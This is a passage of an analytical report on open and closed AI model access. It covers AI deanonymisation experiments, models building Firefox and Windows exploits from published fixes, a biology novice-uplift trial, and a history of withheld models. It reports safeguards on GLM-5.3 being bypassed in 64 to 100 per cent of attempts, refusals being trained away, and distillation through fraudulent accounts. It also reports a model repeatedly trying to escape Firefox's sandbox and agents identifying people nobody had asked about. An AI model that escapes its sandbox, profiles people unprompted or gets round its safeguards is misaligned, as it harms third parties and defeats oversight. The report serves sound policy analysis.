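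Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested how much an agent could learn about a person, starting with their name and employer. The 30 people profiled were first authors of papers at a computer science conference and had given permission. The agent searched the web, kept the pages that seemed to concern the right person, and used what it learned to choose the next search.

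| | Facts per person | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o (closed) | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Qwen3 (open-weight) | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes |

A profile made with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. Qwen3, an open-weight model, found only a fifth as many facts and refused about one request in six. Still, about 15 of its 19 facts (78 per cent) were correct, so it found as many correct facts as the human experts in a ninth of the time. An open-weight model can therefore remove the need for human labour even when it is far behind the best closed model.

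Chen and colleagues then ran the agent with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results. It found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and 92 per cent were correct. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work in one city and about weekends in another. The agent inferred the weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth from these posts. The volunteer confirmed all of it, although no single post had revealed it.

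These comparisons involve different tasks and models of different ages, so they don't show a trend. But the smallest gap comes from the test with the newest open-weight models and web search, which is close to what an attacker would use today. For this kind of identification, the strong version of the claim is nearly right about capability, because withholding the best weights would hardly reduce what someone with Kimi K3 can do. Who gets identified still depends on who has the data and a reason to look.

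### Who the tests leave out

Nearly all the people in these experiments were easy targets. Chen and colleagues' volunteers were unusually visible online, and about half were scholars. Wen and Li chose people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and the Hacker News users had linked their own accounts. Researchers have little choice, because they can score an answer only if they know the correct one, and they don't have it for people who hide well. A whistleblower who posts twice from a new account would be much harder to find than these figures suggest.

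Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall estimate may be too high for this reason, but argue that a cautious attacker should make no more false matches among ordinary users than among the people they tested. That is plausible for accounts with plenty of text, but models guess when they have very little information. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) cites work by Alizadeh and colleagues in which web-browsing models, including a small open-weight Llama, inferred demographic traits from X usernames and made systematically biased guesses when the accounts revealed little.

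None of these experiments measured harms such as people losing jobs, receiving threats or no longer posting. They counted only correct names and facts. A price of a few dollars per person makes many more people worth identifying, but someone must still want to identify them.

### Which defences survive a private model

Refusals depend more than any other defence on who runs the model, and they were weak even on hosted services. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 refused no requests, Anthropic's models refused 2.8 per cent and Google's refused 10.7 per cent, partly because some comments mentioned subjects such as domestic violence. Desai and colleagues also found that refusals were rare. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini did not answer 61 per cent of photo requests, mostly because it refused, but GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, answered all of them.

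These attacks are hard to prevent partly because each step looks like ordinary office work. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, it blocked 6.9 per cent of one model's requests at one stage and nothing else. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect such attacks. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes worked out who people were when nobody had asked them to, so even an honest user may cause the harm.

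Wen and Li had more success with privacy instructions, which cut correct identifications from 75 to 22 per cent in their tests of defences. But in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it, so anyone who could read the agent's search results would have the name too.

None of the hosted service's defences remain when someone runs an open-weight model privately. The user can read those results, delete the privacy instructions and train away any refusals. No provider monitors the requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot make people install a safer version.

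Editing text before publishing it protects the writer equally well against any model, but so far that protection is limited. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages and employers from the Reddit comments, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to 55 per cent. Across the attributes they tested, the tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points where the writer had more or less stated the fact, and by 8 where a reader had to infer it from subtle hints.

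In Wen and Li's tests, at least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85 per cent of a sample of identifiable interviews after the names of people, places and organisations were masked. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful to honest readers. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 anonymisation tools, explains why the number of deleted words can be a misleading measure of protection. A tool may remove a person's sex and the large city they live in but leave their date of birth, which narrows the search far more.

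Language models can also rewrite text to hide its author, and people can run an open-weights model on their own computer to do this without showing the original to a provider. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting gives only partial protection. Chen and colleagues tested another defence, hiding instructions in a personal web page to confuse an agent, and it worked at most 0.23 per cent of the time.

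Limits on access to the data could also restrict what someone can do with a private model. Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. If a forum let each visitor read 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need 89 days to collect 89,000 candidate profiles. But an attacker could use many accounts, and the limits wouldn't affect copies already in circulation, such as the public archive that supplied the Reddit comments for Lermen and colleagues' study.

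Search engines are another point of control. Kimi K3 found most of its confident matches using a commercial search service, which could log or limit such queries even though it doesn't control the model.

Deleting the source can also work. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers file erasure requests, which removed some of the original pages and the copies made from them. An agent that relies on search can't find what was removed. But a model that learned someone's writing during training retains it after the website deletes the posts. The developer can withdraw a closed model, but downloaded copies of an open model will still recognise the author.

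## Experiments on attack and defence

When programmers repair a software flaw, how much the repair protects users depends on how soon it reaches them and whether an attacker studies it first.

### Attacks built from published repairs

Mozilla keeps the source code of its Firefox browser public, and fixes for security flaws appear there before users receive the next version. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone can compare the old and new code to try to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines the patch gap. This gap used to be fairly safe because few people could turn a fix into an attack, and the work was slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

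Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, could do this work without an expert. They gave it a released version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and did not intervene further. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it.

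GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. An attack on one version cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in all, including building a realistic test environment, so someone starting from nothing would pay more for the first attack.

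The six successes are also less independent than they look. A published fix was not enough to attack the most recent versions, so the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that it found the same one in every attempt. Mozilla closed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The same method failed against Google's Chrome after roughly another $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't treat that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

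Even so, the price is very low for a program with about 200 million users. An attacker who makes $2 from each victim would recover the cost of a $1,000 exploit after 500 victims. The attacker would still have to lure people to the page and avoid detection, neither of which the experiment tested.

A closed model had done similar work a few months earlier. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web programs. Mythos Preview turned 8 of them into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 2. This test was easier in some ways than the one GLM-5.3 passed, because that part of Firefox ran on its own and the models had each fix to work from.

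Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Working from the compiled programs, the model built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14. Keeping source code private therefore gives less protection than it used to, at least against the strongest models.

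In Xiao and colleagues' sample, the median fix was public for 19 days before its release. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have 17 days to use it before users could install the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix that goes straight into the next weekly release waits three and a half days on average, so the same attacker would have a day and a half, plus however long people take to restart their browsers.

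Other software updates much more slowly. Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90 per cent of machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI, which ran the GLM-5.3 experiment, is most worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Digital Today describes a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, that attackers used less than ten hours after its disclosure, though it does not establish that they used AI.

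### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version that month. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. The examples it published include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old.

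A few months earlier, AI bug reports had been mostly a nuisance. A model could produce a plausible report in seconds, and a programmer then had to spend hours finding out that it was wrong. Mozilla's early trials with GPT-4 and similar models produced too many false alarms to be useful. Then the models improved, and Mozilla let the model write and run its own tests. If the model could not make the program misbehave, the system dropped the report.

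These counts measure bugs, but an attacker usually has to exploit several Firefox flaws in sequence to break in, and Mozilla does not build exploits to find out which bugs could be used this way. Mozilla also saw in its logs that the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's protections in one particular way. These attempts failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of Firefox after earlier reports from human researchers.

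Mozilla has paid staff and a browser that updates itself. Most open-source projects have neither, and Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of what happens when its models search their code. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
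| Reported to the projects, many of them unchecked | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms rejected only 5.8 per cent of the findings they checked. But the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that a project would not bother to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so the share of useful reports is lower than this figure suggests. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, about five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, received five reports, one of which was a real vulnerability.

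Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how the figures look. However, they agree on the main point that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them.

Estimates of repair time need similar care. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Projects had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average leaves out the slow repairs because it covers only finished ones. Companies patched their own code much faster. Customers of one Anthropic product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

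### Why repairs fall behind

A laboratory can search a thousand programs at once by renting more computers, but it can't add more of the volunteers who know each program well enough to repair it safely. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Between Garrity's count and early November, the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 and the number of patches by 208, or about 57 new findings for every repair. Many of those findings will turn out to be trivial or duplicates, but someone still has to check them to find out which.

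Suppose, as in Landolt and colleagues' model, that a defender needs four weeks to find a flaw and two to repair it, and users take another nine to install the update. If AI makes the search a hundred times faster, the total falls only from 15 weeks to about 11, because the repair still takes two weeks and the update must still be installed on millions of machines that belong to other people. With the same speed-up, an attacker who needed four weeks to find the flaw and four to build an exploit could finish both in under a day, because both steps run on the attacker's own computers.

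Attackers can also learn about a flaw from a fix that is made public before it is released to users. If Firefox had 25 fixes a month and each waited 19 days for release, about 16 would be public but unreleased at any moment. With 423 a month there would be about 268, and an attacker could choose the most useful. Weekly releases would cut that to about 50 if each fix went into the next release. A project that finds flaws faster without releasing fixes faster can therefore make its users less safe for a while. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine them.

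The flaws may eventually run out. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that people could find and machines could not, because an attacker can spend months of expert labour on a single bug. If models find everything that people can, that advantage disappears. This is the safer stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted for software, but Firefox had not clearly reached it by November 2026. That month OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is far fewer than 271, which might mean that the flaws are running out, but OpenAI's search used a different model and may have been less thorough.

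Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of vulnerabilities by rewriting important software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as it enters the code. Both measures help without requiring users to install a later patch, but neither does much for a ten-year-old router whose maker no longer updates it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

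A model can carry out a software attack by itself, but making a virus requires someone to work with cells and chemicals. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models helped people with almost no experience of such work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were given five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

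Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Refusals by the filters therefore cannot explain this result.

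The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with models succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

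The trial could have detected only a large effect on the main outcome, and would probably have missed a model that doubled a novice's chances of success. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13, about two and a half times the rate, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

For models of mid-2025 strength, the result is still mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that open models matched the general ability of that year's best closed models within several months, so people have probably been able to download comparable models for about a year. Nothing in the trial suggests that this access turned large numbers of beginners into competent virologists.

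The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. Participants had particular trouble with a task in which the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models can correct such errors but can't give a beginner manual skill, and the trial's results can't separate these two causes of failure. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they needed to see how someone holds the equipment. The trial's most lasting lesson is probably that a model's high score on a biology exam is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with its help in a laboratory.

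Tests on a computer cannot fill that gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and programming tasks in biology. None of the tasks involved handling a sample, so even a very large benefit from using an LLM would be compatible with Hong and colleagues' result. The trial also did not include trained biologists with bad intentions, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice.

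### Safeguards that have to survive a download

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu helped to write, says that anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and that only one person needs to do so because a copy without safeguards can spread like any other file. People also weaken safeguards by accident, since further training on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse. The framework also says that running and altering the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and skill, so fewer criminals can do it themselves.

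Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, without retraining the model. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer Zhipu, and knows its own defences well, so the comparison may favour Claude.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by other methods, and were no worse at unrelated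 tasks.

Filtering has two limits. The models could still use dangerous information they were given, so a search engine or a stolen document would partly undo the protection. They also had only about 7 billion weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but the knowledge needed to exploit a program overlaps heavily with what is needed to write and repair one.

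Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, with access to web search, and another at hacking contests. Both remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

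That is a much better test than asking the released model a dangerous question and recording its refusal. But it only measures what attackers could do with the methods available at the time, and they can keep the model file for years while methods improve. In Lyptus's experiment, a larger computing budget alone helped as much as about ten months of progress, which suggests leaving a wide safety margin.

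### If every developer kept its weights

Closed weights could make the most difference in the Firefox experiment, but only if the companies hosting the models used their control. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Zhipu's own, and none of the hosts objected. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and otherwise behaved as real attackers would. Closing the weights would therefore not have prevented any of the six exploits if the host was careless. A more careful host might have stopped some of the attempts, and closed weights would then have kept the attacker from moving the model to a private machine to try again.

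Closed weights would also make it harder to find a careless host, since only the developer could offer the model. Barry found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills, but that figure depends on somebody publishing weights. If nobody did, ordinary criminals might wait much longer, while a state could still steal the weights or train its own model.

A longer wait might not have prevented any attack so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert as reporting that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the release of its weights. This is weak evidence that no such attack had happened, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used.

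The results on defence would look much the same, because closed models found most of the flaws in these counts and people would delay updates just as long. But defenders who are not invited to any programme, or who cannot send their code to an outside company, would be worse off because they could no longer run a strong model themselves.

Hong and colleagues used closed models, so their result would not change. Companies could, however, keep their filters on for the public, which they cannot enforce on a downloaded copy. Filtering the training data would still be useful, because someone who stole the weights could train away the refusals but would have to teach the model the missing biology.

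## What past access policies did

Developers have withheld or delayed models several times since 2019. Each decision resembles a natural experiment, because it changed access for some people and not others without a researcher arranging it. But they are poor experiments, because nobody can see what would have happened under the opposite policy, and developers usually changed several other things at the same time.

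Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular group gets it working. Hardly anyone records the last date, so most known delays are measured only up to the day the weights or a hosted service became available, which can be long before a small hospital could use the model.

### GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek R1

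In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages. A few universities received the full model to study. In August two recent graduates of Brown University rebuilt it with about $50,000 worth of computing and published their copy. OpenAI published its own largest version in November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

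The delay in releasing GPT-2 helped defenders a little, since OpenAI used the time to build a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the model's output. But GPT-2 was probably too weak to be much use to a propagandist, so we can't tell from the lack of apparent misuse after its release whether the delay prevented anything.

Meta's attempt to restrict Llama lasted only about a week. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Then someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta could neither recall the file nor find out who had it. Within days programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta had no defensive programme that a longer delay could have helped. Anyone could already pay OpenAI for a stronger model, so the leak mainly let people use a model without a provider being able to monitor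 them. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

OpenAI imposed a different kind of restriction in September 2024, when it began selling o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the raw reasoning from customers, partly to keep competitors from copying it. The Chinese company DeepSeek ended this restriction 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, by publishing the weights of R1, a comparable model that showed its reasoning in full. DeepSeek also released six smaller versions for people with weaker computers. OpenAI had not presented its secrecy as a head start for anybody, so no defenders were using the interval to prepare.

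R1 may also have changed other developers' views on what to withhold. The Chinese company Baidu had kept its models closed but later began publishing weights, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

### Mythos Preview and the invited defenders

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, arguing that it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 50 organisations got access. Amazon's cloud offered the model only to customers on an allow-list, which gave priority to open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

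In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme had admitted one in a thousand.

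Well-chosen partners can protect far more than a thousandth of the public, because a fix to a browser or operating system reaches everyone who installs it. But they can do nothing for a clinic that runs its own old booking software.

Anthropic reported that after about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. According to its figures for open-source projects, only about one report in eight had led to a patch by early November.

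Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The complaint about patches holds up well. The denial is harder to defend because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, though those test attacking more than finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws. It mainly withheld skill at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks.

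How long that skill stayed exclusive depended on who wanted it. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, a comparable model, within the month, but someone who wanted to build exploits on a private machine had to wait about five months for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 reached that level for exploits about three months after the prediction.

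Five months was enough time for a company that could patch its own product in weeks, but not for a volunteer with a long queue of reports. It is also hard to credit Glasswing alone for the repairs that were made. Anthropic reports that the project prompted many other organisations to scan their code with ordinary models. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who defend government systems and infrastructure, so it may also have contributed to repairs made in August.

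### From a closed model to a filtered one

According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic put models of this class on general sale on 9 June 2026, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. It sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable declines the riskiest requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another model, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted users. So since June, Fable's filter has been the main barrier between the public and the model's dangerous skills.

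Three days after the launch, the export-control order led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's filter. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few simple flaws, all already known, and said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without any bypass. If so, the order hardly delayed attackers who were willing to switch to another company's model. But it cut off defenders who relied on Mythos 5, and access to that model was restored first to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but by its account the government had given only verbal evidence.

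OpenAI instead sold GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills, to the public from the start and ran a separate vetted-access scheme for security work. Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for access to advanced cyber abilities on several Anthropic models.

For about two months in 2026, two models of similar hacking skill were available under different policies, the closest this history offers to a controlled comparison. If keeping Mythos Preview off the market held attackers back, the sale of GPT-5.5 should have caused a wave of attacks. Such a wave would be hard to trace to GPT-5.5 because victims rarely know which model an attacker used. The absence of a wave that spring could mean that GPT-5.5's own filters worked or that attackers were slow to adopt the model.

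Vetted access also takes away some of defenders' privacy. Anthropic stores Mythos users' inputs for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it imposed the same rule on Fable's customers. A bank that uses Mythos to check its source code must therefore trust Anthropic's security as well as its own. Anthropic plans a system that would monitor for misuse inside the customer's own storage.

Filters can also block defenders in an emergency. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, hosted models would not process the attacker's commands. As Commey recounts, the staff instead used their own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The main intruder was an internal OpenAI research model, so no rule about outside access could have stopped it.

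### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot staged the release of Kimi K3 over a much shorter period. It opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, as it had promised with a countdown on the Hugging Face page *Kimi-K3* (2026). According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the file is 1.56 terabytes, so downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. For most small organisations, getting the 64 chips needed to run the model is a far bigger obstacle than waiting eleven days.

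The interval gave defenders no exclusive access, because attackers could also use the hosted service. British and American testers assessed the model's hacking ability about a week after launch, which was soon enough to warn people but left almost no time to patch. Even after Zhipu's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, simple techniques could defeat its safeguards.

Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish. Scientific American reports the argument that export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, and that a company that can't serve every user itself gains influence when others host its model. Commey points out that such motives can distort the choice in either direction. If a developer sells access, it profits from restricting the model whether or not that makes anyone safer, while a developer that gives weights away can win users and leave others to deal with the harm from misuse.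 So neither decision is good evidence of how dangerous the developer thinks its model is.

If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, the public might soon have had a similar model anyway. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model nearly as large and promised to publish its weights too.

### Ways around a restriction

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distil it. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, a number that a busy programmer could also reach.

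Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to people the developer won't serve. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so the ban on Chinese customers had delayed the company's access by a day at most. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had reached its models through disguised third-party routes.

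Both American companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The number of exchanges reflects how hard a company tried and doesn't measure how much its model learned. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but the difference in quality between their models is nowhere near that large.

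Restricting Mythos Preview to 200 vetted organisations probably hindered distillation considerably, because fraudulent accounts are much easier to spot in a group that small than among millions of customers. Selling Fable 5 made some distillation easier again. A copier could train on its programming and reasoning, but not on its exploits as long as the filter worked. Anthropic doubts that any developer can build a perfect filter and expects someone to eventually find a general way around those now in use.

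### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints together, and some headlines treated them as a single measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that recognise dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying that the classifiers had fallen short of the standard more capable models require. The company also limited its own staff's use of one new model while testing it. Outside evaluators, including METR, have access similar to that of employees.

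It is too early to measure the effect of the pause on releases, which will depend on how soon someone else sells the same abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a pause of several months will keep an ability from the public only if Anthropic is unusually far ahead or its competitors pause too.

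Anthropic also held back its next model by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimated effect is only about a twentieth of six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

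Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to achieve more if it continues the whole time AI is taking over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Unlike a single postponement, a wait for every new model adds up, but slowly, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse.

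Three days is short, but the training delay was mainly meant to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. If a theft would give a hostile state a capability about 165 days (five and a half months) early, lowering the chance of theft by two percentage points would delay that state by 3.3 days on average (165 × 0.02), about as much as the forecasters' whole estimate. Better security that lowered the chance by 20 points would delay it by about a month on average.

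Researchers will struggle to separate the effects of these restraints from the effects of everything else that changed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, was moving more than 100 others, and had tightened its internal security. Anthropic had also just listed its shares on the stock market.

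### How long the delays were, and for whom

| What the developer or government withheld | Who kept access | What ended or undercut the restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI and a few universities | Two graduates' copy, then OpenAI's own release | About 6 months, then 264 days |
| Llama's weights, February 2023 | Approved researchers | A leak | 7 days |
| o1-preview's weights and raw reasoning, September 2024 | OpenAI; customers could use the service | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
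| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | GPT-5.5 as a hosted service; GLM-5.3 for private exploit-building | Under a month; about 5 months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No customers at first | GPT-5.5, for the flaws in dispute | None |
| Kimi K3's weights, July 2026 | Moonshot; customers could use the service | Moonshot's own release | 11 days |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Staff and outside evaluators | Nothing yet | Not yet known |

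Apart from Anthropic's current pause, none of these restrictions stopped a capability from spreading. The sample is biased, though, because a model that a developer built and kept secret would not appear in the table.

The restrictions delayed access by up to about nine months, and in some cases not at all. The delay was shortest where a rival already sold something similar or the developer had given the file to many people, and longer where copying took money and skill.

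The access policies had a larger effect on who had the capability in the meantime. From April to September 2026, Mozilla could search its browser for flaws with Mythos Preview, while a criminal who wanted a model that strong without a provider watching probably could not get one. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in that time, but many volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports they received. This supports the moderate claim that control affects when disruption comes and whom it hurts. However, the benefit went mainly to users of organisations that could ship their own repairs quickly.

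### If Chinese developers stop publishing

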